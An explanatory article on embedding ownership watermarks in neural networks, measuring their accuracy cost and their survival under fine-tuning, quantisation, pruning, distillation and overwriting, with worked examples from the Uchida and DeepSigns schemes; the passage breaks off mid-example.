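# Neural network watermarking: accuracy cost and survival under fine-tuning, quantisation and compression

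## What a model watermark is and how its cost and survival are measured

A model watermark is a signal that a developer embeds in a trained neural network and can later read back with a secret key, usually to show where a copy of the network came from. Researchers took the idea from photographs, film and music, where owners have hidden identifying marks in files for decades. In both cases, the main difficulty is making a mark that changes the file too little for anyone to mind but survives editing and compression.

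A neural network receives an image or a sentence as a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds them up and passes the results on. The network learns its weights in training. The results that its inner layers compute for a given input are its activations. Training usually starts with random weights and adjusts them step by step to lower a training objective, which measures how far the network's answers are from the wanted ones. Large language models have billions of weights, and many different settings of them perform almost equally well. This makes watermarking possible. Li, Wang and Barni (2021) explain in *A survey of Deep Neural Network watermarking techniques* that a network often has more capacity than its task needs, which lets the developer choose weights that perform the task and also carry a message.

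### Copies without labels

A finished model is a file of numbers, and the numbers contain no record of who made them. Hugging Face (2026), the company behind the largest public site for sharing models, counted 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025. By July 2026 the site held 2.9 million models, according to *modelDNA* (2026), a method for tracing which model descends from which. Uploaders can choose to state what their model derives from, but nobody verifies it. More than 60% of the models have no documented parent.

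Even when the parent model is known, information gets lost. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) compared the licences of about 320,000 parent-and-child pairs on the site. The child's licence differed from the parent's in 15% of pairs, and was often looser. The child's description was on average about half as long as the parent's.

A watermark is an attempt to prepare evidence of a model's origin in advance, since its owner cannot count on a confession or a mistake to reveal it. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) recounts how an anonymous user uploaded a large language model called Miqu in January 2024. The head of the French company Mistral later confirmed that it was an internal model and that an employee of a business partner had leaked it. In the same year, a team released Llama3-V without crediting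 the open model it was built on, and withdrew it after public criticism. Questions about a model's origin can also arise without theft. In March 2026 a programmer discovered that Composer 2, a model from the coding company Cursor, was built on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, the clue was a model name that Cursor had forgotten to change in its network traffic. Moonshot's statement, which Willison (2026) reproduced, described the use as part of an authorised commercial partnership.

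### Where the mark sits and how the owner reads it

A developer can watermark a network in three ways. The first is to put a pattern in the weights that can be detected only with the key. The second is to make the inner layers produce a particular pattern of activations whenever the network receives a secret input. The third is to train the network to give chosen answers to a trigger set, which is a collection of secret inputs, such as a hundred abstract pictures that each have an arbitrary label. *SEW* (2026), which studies trigger-set watermarks, compares this training to planting a backdoor, a hidden function that only certain inputs activate.

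Marks in weights or activations require white-box verification, in which the owner inspects the suspect model's internals. Trained responses allow black-box verification, in which the owner sends queries and checks the answers. A paid online service permits only the black-box kind. But people who reuse a network often keep its inner layers and replace the last ones, and a mark that shows only in the answers can disappear with the layers that produced them. For this reason, *MeMark* (2026), a scheme for spiking neural networks (whose units exchange brief pulses), reads its mark mainly from the network's internal states.

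To put a mark in weights or activations, developers usually add an embedding term to the training objective, so that training reduces errors in both the task and the mark. In 2021, Li and his co-authors thought this was unavoidable because the effect of writing directly into finished weights would be hard to predict. Later schemes do write into finished models. *HDMark* (2026), for example, marks finished hyperdimensional computing models, an unusual type that classifies by comparing vectors of about 10,000 numbers. It can give each distributed copy of a model a different 64-bit identity without retraining.

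Watermarks in generated text and images differ from model watermarks. A typical text watermark alters a language model's choice of words so that a detector can recognise the text later. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveys the equivalents for images. These watermarks help to trace a passage or an image, but they do not in general establish whose weights are running on a server, and someone who holds the weights can often skip the marking step. In borderline cases, developers train the weights to produce watermarked text, so that the marking travels with them. Xu and colleagues still class these as text watermarks because their purpose is to trace text.

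Xu and colleagues use "fingerprint" both for embedded marks and for traits that a model already has, such as regularities in its weights that models derived from it inherit. These existing traits are not watermarks, and they do not reduce the model's accuracy because nobody has changed the model to add them.

### Demands that pull against each other

Li and colleagues arrange the main demands on a watermark as a triangle of fidelity (the model does its task as well as before), robustness (the mark survives changes to the model) and capacity (the number of bits the mark carries). The surest way to protect a bit is to spread it over many weights so that no small change can flip it, but this leaves fewer weights for other bits. Error-correcting codes also reduce capacity, because they add spare bits to repair damaged ones. A "zero-bit" mark, which is only present or absent, is generally more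 robust than a "multi-bit" mark, but a multi-bit mark can encode a customer number that lets the developer identify who leaked the copy.

The owner also wants few false claims and a mark that stays secret. *modelDNA* treats a false accusation as the worst failure of a tracing tool, worse than a missed copy. Secrecy matters because someone who can locate a mark can attack it. *PathMark* (2026) is a scheme for language models that route each input through a few of many sub-networks. To keep the mark hidden, it requires the routing statistics on ordinary inputs to look the same as in an unmarked model.

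### What ordinary users do to the weights

Most people who alter a published model don't know about its watermark and aren't trying to remove it. *PathMark* lists fine-tuning, pruning and quantisation as common post-processing. A watermark's durability is its ability to survive such routine changes. It is harder for a watermark to withstand someone who knows the method and wants to remove it, and Li and colleagues treat this separately as security.

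Fine-tuning is further training on new data. Users do it because adapting a finished model takes far less computation than training one from scratch. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, mostly by a little. LoRA, a variant that takes less computation, leaves a layer's table of weights, W, unchanged. It learns two thin tables, B and A, and adds their product to W, so the layer computes with W + BA. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, and thin tables 16 numbers wide, the user trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that developers adapt most generative models with LoRA and its relatives, but almost always fine-tune classifiers in full. The great majority of watermarks that Li and colleagues surveyed in 2021 were for image classifiers, so a mark's survival in those tests is, by itself, little evidence that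 it would survive the ways people adapt language models now.

Quantisation rounds each weight to one of a few permitted values, sixteen of them at 4 bits. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 3.5 at 4 bits, ignoring a small overhead, which can determine whether it fits on a home computer. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) gives lower memory use and faster running as the reasons for quantising. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that quantised models' share of downloads among the most popular models on Hugging Face rose from 3.8% in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025. In Laufer and colleagues' family tree of models, 13 of the 18 direct descendants of IBM's Granite 3.1 are quantised versions, so a watermark that does not survive quantisation would be missing from most of the 18.

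Pruning sets some weights to zero, usually the smallest, so that a model can run on a phone or an embedded chip. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging them. Hobbyists like merging because it can bring together the skills of several fine-tuned models without training. If only one of two averaged models has a watermark, the merged model keeps it at half strength. Merged models are less common than quantised ones. Longpre and colleagues report that merged models made up 1.3% of downloads in 2025.

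Distillation is the most drastic change because it keeps none of the old weights. The user trains a new model to imitate the old one's outputs, commonly to get a smaller model that performs nearly as well. A mark in the old weights does not transfer to the new ones, but a trained response might if it appears in the outputs that the new model imitates. Distillation is also a disputed form of copying. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reported OpenAI's allegation in September 2026 that Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models on a wide scale.

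### Putting numbers on cost and survival

Accuracy cost is the unmarked model's test accuracy minus the marked model's. If the unmarked model classifies 94.2% of test images correctly and the marked model 93.7%, the cost is 0.5 percentage points, or 50 images in a test of 10,000. In a test of that size, a gap of 0.1 or 0.2 points is hard to distinguish from chance. The cost can be negative, since the embedding term sometimes keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely.

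Accuracy can also stay the same when individual predictions change. If watermarking makes a model misclassify 300 images it used to get right and correctly classify 300 it used to get wrong, the accuracy cost is zero even though 600 predictions have changed. *HDMark* therefore reports how often the marked and unmarked models agree. Its own mark left at least 99.6% of predictions unchanged, while a trigger set in the same kind of model lowered accuracy by up to 8.3 points and changed up to 24.5% of predictions.

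For language models, many papers report perplexity instead of accuracy. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts real text, so lower is better. It is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to each word or word fragment that actually came next. A model that gives every correct next fragment a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. If a watermark raises that to 8.2, the model has become 2.5% worse at predicting text by this measure, though perplexity alone does not show whether the model's answers to questions have got worse.

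Bit error rate (BER) measures how well a multi-bit mark survives. If the owner reads back 64 bits and 6 are wrong, the BER is 6/64, or about 0.09. Random guessing would get half the bits wrong on average, so a BER of about 0.5 means the mark is gone.

The decision threshold is the lowest share of matching bits that counts as finding the mark, so an imperfect reading can still be good evidence. With a 100-bit mark, an unrelated model should match about 50 bits, with a standard deviation of 5, and about one time in twenty it will match 58 or more. In *SoK*, a comparison of eleven watermarks for image classifiers, Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) measured the thresholds instead of assuming them. They tried 100 random keys on sets of 20 or 30 unmarked networks and placed each threshold where an unmarked network would pass 5% of the time.

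The threshold was 0.58 for the weight watermark that Uchida and colleagues published in 2017, as coin-tossing predicts. For a trigger set with random labels, it was 0.15 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and 0.007 on ImageNet, which has a thousand, because a network is less likely to match a random label by chance when there are more classes. Coin-tossing doesn't predict the threshold for Frontier Stitching, a scheme in which the "secret" answer is the correct class of a slightly altered image. Unmarked networks often get that class right anyway, so the threshold on ImageNet had to be 0.72.

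A 5% error rate is fine for comparing schemes in a laboratory but far too high for accusing anyone. An owner who searched 2.9 million models with it would flag 145,000 unrelated ones. *HDMark* sets a stricter threshold of 45 matching bits out of 64, which random bits would reach about once in 1,300 tries, so the same search would still flag more than 2,000 models. Longer marks solve this problem in theory. With 256 bits and one in ten of them wrong, the odds of a chance match are below one in a trillion trillion, provided that the bits read from unrelated models behave like independent coin tosses.

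For detectors that return a score rather than a row of bits, papers often give the true positive rate (TPR) at a fixed false positive rate (FPR). Suppose a tester scores 1,000 unmarked texts and sets the threshold so that 10 of them exceed it, which fixes the FPR at 1%. If 850 of 1,000 marked texts exceed the same threshold, the TPR at 1% FPR is 85%. Detectors should be compared at the same FPR because any detector can catch every marked text by flagging everything.

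All these figures need to be reported with the altered model's performance, because enough random noise will erase any mark but also make the model useless. Lukas and colleagues count a mark as removed only if the altered model loses at most five percentage points of accuracy.

### Proof of origin and proof of integrity

The discussion so far has assumed an owner who wants the mark to last. A hospital that installs a diagnostic model instead needs a check that fails if anyone has changed the weights, so that it knows the file on its server is exactly the one the developer tested. A single mark cannot test both origin and integrity. If a supplier quietly quantises the model to save memory, the origin test should still pass because the model is the developer's, but the integrity test should fail because these are no longer the weights the developer approved.

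In 2021 Li and colleagues listed neural network watermarks as "robust only". Research on fragile watermarks, which break when someone alters the model, has grown quickly since then, according to *A survey of fragile model watermarking*. *A comprehensive survey of watermarking techniques for copyright protection and integrity verification* (Liu and Xu, 2026) covers both purposes. The term "integrity" has no settled meaning. Li and colleagues use it for a watermark that reads back without error from an unchanged model, and Lukas and colleagues use it for the absence of the watermark from unrelated models. Here it means that nobody has altered the weights. Developers can let others check this without embedding anything in the weights by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the model file that is practically certain to change if even one bit of the file changes.

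## A watermark written into the weights during training

*Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (Uchida, Nagai and colleagues, 2017) introduced the earliest method for watermarking a network's weights, which is also one of the simplest. It hides a string of bits in one layer of an image classifier, and the owner needs white-box access to read them. *Digital Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks* (Nagai, Uchida and colleagues, 2018) is an extended version of the paper with more tests.

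### From a layer's filters to a row of bits

The layer is convolutional, so its weights come in small blocks called filters, which the network slides across the image. The smallest layer in the tests has 64 filters of 576 weights each, or 36,864 weights. The researchers avoided the network's last layers, which users often replace.

To read the mark, the owner first averages the filters position by position, which turns 64 filters into a single list of 576 averages, called w. Averaging is useful because the order of the filters is arbitrary. Anyone can shuffle them, adjust the next layer to match and get a network that behaves identically, and the averages will not change. (The protection is incomplete. Shuffling the filters of the previous layer rearranges the entries of w, so the owner would have to undo the shuffle before reading.)

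The owner then multiplies w by a secret matrix X, which has one row for each bit of the message and one column for each entry of w. Row j gives a single number, the projection:

z_j = X_j1·w_1 + X_j2·w_2 + … + X_j576·w_576

Bit j is 1 if the projection is zero or more, and 0 if it is negative. Suppose w has only three entries: 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3. A row of X containing 1, −2 and −0.5 gives 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.25, so that bit is 1. A row containing −1, 0.5 and 0.4 gives −0.13, so that bit is 0.

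An untrained or unmarked network gives random bits. To make the network give the right ones, the developer adds an embedding term to the training objective. A standard function, the sigmoid, squeezes each projection into a number between 0 and 1:

y_j = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_j))

The embedding term treats y_j as the probability that bit j is 1 and applies cross-entropy, the usual penalty for wrong classifications. If the wanted bit is b_j, the term is:

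E_R = −Σ [ b_j·log(y_j) + (1 − b_j)·log(1 − y_j) ]

The full training objective is E = E_0 + λE_R, where E_0 measures errors in the classification task and λ, which the researchers set to 0.01, controls the strength of the mark. Training adjusts the network's weights until they give the right answers when multiplied by X, which stays fixed. This reverses the usual arrangement in a classifier, where training adjusts the multipliers and the data stay fixed.

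A bit's margin is the distance of its projection from zero on the correct side. A bit with margin m adds log(1 + e^(−m)) to the embedding term, and this amount is close to e^(−m) once m is above about 3. Training therefore keeps pushing the projection away from zero after the bit reads correctly, but less and less strongly. How much the mark can survive depends mostly on this margin.

### Three designs of the secret matrix

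Uchida and colleagues compared three ways of filling in X, each time writing 256 bits into the layer with 576 averages. They trained the network on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

In the "direct" design, each row of X has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so each bit is the sign of one average. In the "diff" design, each row has a 1 and a −1, so each bit depends on which of two averages is larger. In the "random" design, the developer draws every entry of X from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so every bit depends on all 576 averages.

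| Design of X | Test error | Embedding term after training | Margin this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mark | 8.04% | – | – |
| Direct | 8.21% | 0.124 | 2.0 |
| Diff | 8.37% | 0.062 | 2.7 |
| Random | 7.97% | 0.000476 | 7.65 |

The margins in the last column follow from the embedding term if its reported values are averages per bit. The published formula is a sum over all bits, but the reported values can only be averages. When the researchers read an unmarked network, 136 of the 256 bits (53.1%) were wrong. Each wrong bit adds at least log 2, about 0.69, so the sum would have been at least 94, but they reported 1.066. The direct design offers another check because its projection is one averaged weight. The margin of 2.0 should therefore appear in the weights themselves, and the researchers' plot of the weights shows a new peak near 2.

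The random design gets a larger margin because many small changes add up. To move a projection by 1 in the direct design, training has to move one average by 1, so the 64 weights behind it must shift by 1 on average. In the random design, training can instead move all 576 averages by a few thousandths or less, each in the direction that its entry in X favours. The classifier can tolerate these small shifts much more easily than a few very large weights.

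Large weights are also conspicuous. The direct and diff designs visibly changed the distribution of the layer's weights, but the random design did not in the researchers' plots. Later work disputed the result for the random design. *RIGA* (2019), a scheme designed to be harder to spot, cites a finding by Wang and Kerschbaum that existing white-box marks changed the distribution enough to be visible by eye. This is plausible because, with X fixed, a large margin requires larger averages. *RIGA* also describes a stronger attack, training a second network to tell marked weights from unmarked ones.

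### Why the mark costs almost no accuracy

With the random design, the marked network misclassified 7 fewer images out of 10,000 than the unmarked one, a difference of 0.07 percentage points that is due to chance. The number of errors made by a network with an 8% error rate would vary by about 27 from one test set of this size to another, so even the diff design's 0.33-point accuracy loss is hard to tell from zero.

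Later tests on other networks support the result. Yao, Song and Jin (2025), in *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, rebuilt the scheme as a baseline for their own and used it to mark two classifiers on each of five image datasets. The effect on accuracy ranged from a gain of 0.47 points to a loss of 0.62, and six of the ten marked networks were slightly more accurate than their unmarked versions.

The cost was much higher when Nagai and colleagues wrote the mark straight into a finished network. They dropped the classification task from the objective and asked only that the new averages stay close to the old ones, w_0:

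½·‖w − w_0‖² + λE_R

At λ = 1 the mark did not take, and 32.4% of its bits read wrongly. At λ = 10 every bit was right, but test error rose from 8.04% to 10.57%. At λ = 100 it reached 13.00%, an accuracy cost of almost five points. (These strengths are not comparable with the earlier 0.01, because λ now weighs the mark against a distance instead of classification errors.)

How far the weights move is a poor guide to how much accuracy falls. A classifier depends heavily on some combinations of its weights and hardly at all on others, but the distance penalty treats them all alike. The rest of the network also cannot adjust. When the task loss E_0 stays in the objective, any change that hurts classification raises it, and training either avoids the change or compensates for it elsewhere. Nagai and colleagues point out that many settings of the weights classify well, so the embedding term only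 has to steer training towards one that also carries the message.

A second experiment confirms that the missing task caused the problem, and that a finished network can be marked with little loss of accuracy. The researchers trained an unmarked CIFAR-10 network for a second round, using the task and the embedding term together. Its test error was 7.70%, against 7.66% for a network that had the same second round without a mark. A developer can therefore train one model and then give each customer a copy with a different message. The marking also works without the original labels. When the researchers used the finished network's own predictions instead, the test error was 7.75% with the mark and 7.86% without it. A platform could therefore mark a model on its owner's behalf, as long as it had suitable images.

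### Fine-tuning

A bit flips only if a change to the weights moves its projection by more than its margin. Fine-tuning changes the weights in ways unrelated to X, so these changes mostly cancel out in the projection.

Nagai and colleagues fine-tuned the marked CIFAR-10 network on the same images, without the embedding term, and then read all 256 bits correctly. The embedding term rose from 0.000476 to 0.000866, so the typical margin fell from about 7.65 to 7.05. They also marked a network while training it on Caltech-101, a set of photographs in 101 categories, and then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. The typical margin of that mark fell from about 5.1 to about 4.2, again with no bit errors.

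Other groups got less consistent results. In the survey by Li and colleagues, the mark survived 20 passes through the same CIFAR-10 data without an error. Yao and colleagues could still read 92% to 100% of the 256 bits correctly after replacing the classifier's last layer and fine-tuning for 100 passes on a different image collection. But in *Robust DNN Watermarking via Fixed Embedding Weights with Optimized Distribution*, Tondi, Costanzo and Barni (2022) found that the mark was only somewhat robust to fine-tuning, and only when the message was very short. They put it in DenseNet-40, a network with a different layout, and fine-tuned for only 10 passes on 70% of the original data. With a 128-bit message, the BER was 0.06 on CIFAR-10 and 0.09 on a traffic-sign dataset. When they retrained the network from one of these tasks to the other, the BER was always above 0.17.

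None of these retests reports margins, so the reason for the disagreement is uncertain. One possible reason is the size of the weights. Smaller weights tend to give smaller projections, and Tondi and colleagues observed, while testing their own scheme, that DenseNet's weights are much closer to zero than those of another network they used. A BER of 0.09 on 128 bits is still strong evidence of origin, because about 116 correct bits would almost never occur by chance. But it is a problem for an owner who needs to read an exact customer number and has not added error correction.

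The mark's survival also depends on which layers the user fine-tunes. When Yao and colleagues froze everything except the marked layer and the last layer, the share of correct bits in one network fell to 70%, compared with 97% when they fine-tuned all the weights for the same new task. With the other layers frozen, nearly all of the adaptation had to happen in the marked layer. The network's accuracy on the new task was also 50% instead of 72%, so this was not a practical way to remove the mark. Later designers tried to make weight marks that fine-tuning disturbs less. *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Watermarking to Fine-tuning* (2025), for instance, uses frequency components of the weights.

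### Rounding, pruning and distillation

Nagai and colleagues tested pruning instead of quantisation, which they expected to do less harm. The effect of quantisation can be estimated from the margin.

Suppose a user rounds every weight in the layer to the nearest of a set of values spaced q apart. Each weight then moves by at most q/2 in either direction. If these errors are independent and uniformly distributed, their standard deviation is q/√12, or about 0.29q. Averaging over 64 filters divides this by √64 = 8, leaving 0.036q. The projection adds up 576 of these averaged errors, each multiplied by a random entry of X, which multiplies the standard deviation by √576 = 24. Each projection therefore has noise with a standard deviation of about 0.87q.

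The size of q depends on the range of the weights, which the researchers did not report. If the weights range from −0.5 to 0.5, 8 bits allow 256 values with gaps of 1/255, 4 bits allow 16 with gaps of 1/15, and 2 bits allow 4 with gaps of 1/3.

| Precision | Gap q | Noise in each projection | Typical margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 0.0039 | 0.003 | 7.65 |
| 4 bits | 0.067 | 0.06 | 7.65 |
| 2 bits | 0.33 | 0.3 | 7.65 |

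A typical bit is safe at all of these precisions. Some bits have smaller margins, but the embedding term limits how small they can be. Even if one bit accounted for the term's total across all bits, 256 × 0.000476 = 0.122, its margin would be about 2.0, which is 35 times the noise at 4-bit precision.

A few unusually large weights might stretch the assumed range to between −2 and 2. The gaps would then be four times wider and the noise at 4 bits would rise to 0.23, but the mark should still survive. The estimate is least reliable at 2 bits, where most weights would round to the same one or two values and the errors would no longer be independent. The calculation also covers only rounding that is random with respect to X, not changes aimed at the mark. A row of 576 random entries has a length of about 24, so moving w by 0.32 in exactly the right direction shifts the projection by 7.65 and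 brings a typical bit to the point of flipping. A random change would have to be about 24 times as large to have a comparable effect.

Pruning usually removes the smallest weights first, and these contribute least to the projections. When the researchers set the marked layer's weights to zero, starting with the smallest, there were no bit errors until they had removed more than 65% of the weights. At 80%, only 2 of the 256 bits were wrong. They did not report how accurately the pruned network classified images, but compared their figures with published pruning rates for two well-known networks, where engineers had removed between 16% and 78% of the weights in each convolutional layer. Li and colleagues removed weights at random, which harms the classifier more. Removing 10% of the smallest layer's weights raised test error from 7.97% to 10.23%, and the mark could still be read without error.

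Distillation erases the mark, since none of the old weights remain. Nagai and colleagues trained a new network with the same layout, from random starting weights, to reproduce the marked network's predictions on CIFAR-10. Its test error was 8.40%, compared with 8.05% for the original, and the watermark read from its weights had a bit error rate (BER) of 0.54. The researchers did not consider distillation a major threat in practice, since the copier needs data very similar to the original training data.

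### Writing a second mark over the first

The mark is much weaker against an attacker who knows the method, and Lukas and colleagues later removed it in their comparison of eleven schemes. Nagai and colleagues had already tried the most obvious attack, which is to embed another message in the same layer using a new secret matrix and does not require the owner's key. The table gives the BER of the original 256-bit mark after this attack.

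| Averages in the marked layer | Second mark of 256 bits | 512 bits | 1,024 bits | 2,048 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| 1,152 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| 2,304 | 0.004 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

The attack cost nothing in accuracy. Test error stayed below 8% in both of the larger layers, whatever the length of the second mark.

A second watermark disturbs the first less in larger layers. The attacker's changes line up with the new matrix but are roughly random with respect to the old one. In the layer with 2,304 averages, each row of the matrix has a length of about 48 instead of 24, so the attacker can achieve the same margin by moving the averages half as far, which also moves the old projections less. A longer second message disturbs the first mark more, because the averages must satisfy more constraints at once and therefore move further.

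An attacker can also overwrite the watermark by embedding a second one more strongly. When Yao and colleagues did this with λ a thousand times higher than the owner's, only 54% of the original bits still matched in one of their tests, which is close to chance, and the network's accuracy barely changed. The attacker has to either find the layer that holds the owner's watermark or mark every layer, which takes much more computation.

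At a BER of 0.31, the owner can still match 177 of the 256 bits. If the bits of unrelated networks behave like coin tosses, a match that good would occur by chance less than once in a billion tries. The message is too damaged to read, but there is still good evidence that the mark was once there. The overwritten mark would not meet the far stricter threshold of 226 bits that Yao and colleagues set to keep the odds of passing by chance below 1 in 2^128.

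If both marks are readable, both sides can claim the network. Yao and colleagues suggest that the real owner can settle this by producing a version with only the original mark, since the attacker has no such version.

A forger can cause a similar dispute without changing the weights. Anyone who has the network can draw random rows for a matrix, choose any message, and reverse the signs of the rows that give the wrong bit, so that the matrix extracts the chosen message perfectly. In a version of this attack, Yao and colleagues trained a false key to fit a made-up message, and it matched 100% of the bits. A matching matrix is therefore weak evidence unless the owner can show that it existed before the dispute or that nobody could have fitted it to the weights afterwards. Yao and colleagues' scheme is designed to prevent such fitting. It computes the message from the key with a cryptographic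 hash, so any change to the key also changes the message it has to match.

### How many bits fit in a layer

Nagai and colleagues wrote 1,024 bits into 576 averages and 2,048 bits into 1,152 averages, and read both back without an error. These results show that their advice to embed fewer bits than there are averages in the layer is too cautious. They had reasoned that a longer message sets more conditions than there are numbers to adjust in training.

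Each bit only requires its projection to fall on the correct side of zero, which is a much weaker condition than equalling a particular value. The advice would be right for exact values, because more than 576 equations in 576 unknowns generally have no solution. With sign conditions, the watermark has the same form as a perceptron, a simple unit that adds up weighted inputs and outputs the sign. The rows of X are the inputs and the averages are the weights. If the inputs are random, a large perceptron with N weights can satisfy about 2N sign conditions. *Storage of correlated patterns in a perceptron* traces this result to a geometrical argument by Cover in 1965 and later work by Gardner in 1988.

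| Averages in the layer | Predicted limit | Longest error-free message tested | Shortest message with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 1,152 bits | 1,024 bits | 2,048 bits (BER 0.28) |
| 1,152 | 2,304 bits | 2,048 bits | 4,096 bits (BER 0.26) |
| 2,304 | 4,608 bits | 4,096 bits | none tested |

The 4,096-bit results come from Li and colleagues, and the others from Nagai and colleagues. All the results agree with the prediction, but the tested lengths are too far apart to locate the limit precisely.

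A message close to the limit is readable but less protected. In the layer with 576 averages, the typical margin is about 7.65 for 256 bits and 7.1 for 512, then drops to 2.7 for 1,024. Few settings of the averages satisfy so many conditions, and those that do leave some projections close to zero. Such a message may still survive mild changes. In Li and colleagues' tests, a 4,096-bit mark in the largest layer survived both fine-tuning on the original data and the random removal of 10% of the layer's weights. Against an attacker who writes a second mark, the useful capacity is smaller than the number of bits that fit. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) based a new definition of capacity on this in *Revisiting the Information Capacity of Neural Network Watermarks*. They treat the network as a noisy communication channel and estimate an upper bound on how much of the owner's message can survive overwriting.

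## A watermark written into the activations: DeepSigns

A second weight watermark can erase the first because both sit in the same averaged weights. Rouhani, Chen and Koushanfar (2018) tried to avoid this in *DeepSigns* by putting the mark in the activations of a hidden layer (any layer between the input and the output). Activations depend on the input as well as the weights, so the mark appears only when the owner runs certain secret images through the network, and the owner still needs white-box access to read it.

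### Clusters that carry bits

Suppose a layer has 512 neurons. Each image produces 512 activations, one per neuron, which together define a point in 512-dimensional space. Images of the same class tend to land near one another. DeepSigns models each class as a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud of points around a centre, and the whole layer as a mixture of these clouds. The centre of a cloud is the average activation of each neuron over the images of that class. DeepSigns embeds the watermark in these centres.

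The owner picks one or more classes at random and uses some of their training images as secret key inputs (about 1% of the training data in the tests). The owner also draws a secret random matrix A and chooses a message. The matrix turns numbers into bits as in the scheme of Uchida and colleagues, but it multiplies the centre of each marked class, μ_k, instead of averaged weights.

Training then adds two terms to the usual objective. One shapes the clouds:

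λ_1 [ Σ ‖μ_k − f(x)‖² − Σ ‖μ_k − μ_i‖² ]

Here f(x) is the list of activations for an image x from a marked class k, and i runs over the unmarked classes. The first sum pulls the activations of a marked class towards their centre, and the second pushes that centre away from the others. When the activations form a tight cluster, a small set of key images gives a good estimate of the centre. The space around the cluster also lets it move without overlapping another class.

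The other term embeds the watermark. It is the same cross-entropy penalty used to embed a watermark in weights, summed over the bits of all marked classes and multiplied by λ_2. Rouhani and colleagues set both λ_1 and λ_2 to 0.01.

To read the mark, the owner runs the key images through the suspect network, averages the activations, multiplies the average by A and compares the resulting bits with the message. Rouhani and colleagues treat the network as the owner's if every bit in a marked layer matches.

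DeepSigns also has a separate version for the output layer, which needs only black-box access. It uses a trigger set of random images with random labels, chosen so that their activations fall in regions where there is little training data. The developer starts with 20 times as many images as needed, fine-tunes the network on them, and keeps only those that the marked network labels as intended and the unmarked network does not. This version shows only whether the mark is present.

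### Accuracy and durability in the original tests

The table gives test accuracy for each version. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

| Network and dataset | No mark | Hidden-layer mark | Output-layer mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, MNIST | 98.54% | 98.13% (4 bits) | 98.59% |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 78.47% | 80.70% (4 bits) | 81.46% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 91.42% | 92.02% (128 bits) | 91.48% |
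| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.72% | not tested | 74.21% |

The hidden-layer mark lowered accuracy by 0.41 points on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, where the marked networks were more accurate than unmarked ones. Rouhani and colleagues attribute the gains to the added loss terms. Extra training could also be responsible, at least for the output-layer version, which the developer adds by fine-tuning a finished network. The paper reports no unmarked network with the same extra training, so the watermark's true effect on accuracy is uncertain.

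For the fine-tuning test, Rouhani and colleagues trained the marked networks further on the original data without the added terms. After 50, 100 and 200 passes, the BER was zero in all three networks with a hidden-layer mark. The small CIFAR-10 network's accuracy after 200 passes is 59.86% in the preprint but 78.89% in the later version, with a BER of zero in both. None of these tests moved a network to a new task, which would disturb the activations more.

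DeepSigns tests pruning by setting the smallest weights to zero and fine-tuning the rest. It reports that the hidden-layer mark survived the removal of up to 90% of weights on MNIST and 99% on CIFAR-10, although elsewhere it gives a limit of 80% for the Wide ResNet. It does not test quantisation.

The mark also survived overwriting, with a BER of zero even when the attacker knew which layer to target. This may be because an attacker who doesn't know which classes are marked will often choose others, and moving the centre for one class need not disturb the centre for another. Rouhani and colleagues contrast this with the BER of 0.31 to 0.53 that Nagai and colleagues measured after overwriting a weight watermark.

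A zero BER on a 4-bit mark is weak evidence, however, because an unrelated network would match all four bits about once in 16 tries. Only the Wide ResNet's 128-bit message was long enough to identify an owner. Rouhani and colleagues argue that activations offer more room than weights, but they could embed at most 64 bits on MNIST and 128 on CIFAR-10, while Nagai and colleagues had fitted 1,024 bits into 576 averaged weights.

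### The higher cost on ImageNet

When Lukas and colleagues later put a hidden-layer DeepSigns mark into a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, accuracy fell by more than three percentage points. The other schemes in their comparison lowered it by about one point. The DeepSigns result is consistent with the 0.51-point drop in the table, because Rouhani and colleagues tested only the output-layer version on ImageNet.

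Lukas and colleagues also had to change the method. They replicated the CIFAR-10 result with ten marked classes and 10 bits in each. On ImageNet, however, when they marked more than one class, accuracy kept falling and the added terms did not settle, even after an extensive search for better settings. They eventually marked a single class with 100 bits and alternated two batches of ordinary training with one batch that embedded the mark. They had no source code to check their version against, and the public repository for *DeepSigns* lists the library only as compiled files.

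The instability may come partly from the sum that pushes centres apart, which has no limit, so the objective keeps improving as the distances grow. With one marked class, the sum contains 9 distances on CIFAR-10 but 999 on ImageNet, so it pushes much harder at the same λ_1. The alternating schedule may have reduced accuracy further, because every third batch contained images of only one class out of a thousand. Differences in the general set-up are a less likely explanation, since Lukas and colleagues used the same kind of network for the schemes that lost less accuracy. The three-point loss therefore applies to an adapted DeepSigns, and a version tuned for many classes might do better.

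### Two neurons change places

The accuracy cost matters less than another weakness, which comes from the order of the neurons. Take a network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output. For an input of 1, the first neuron has an activation of 2 and the second 0.5. The output multiplies the first by 1 and the second by 4, and adds the results:

1 × 2 + 4 × 0.5 = 4

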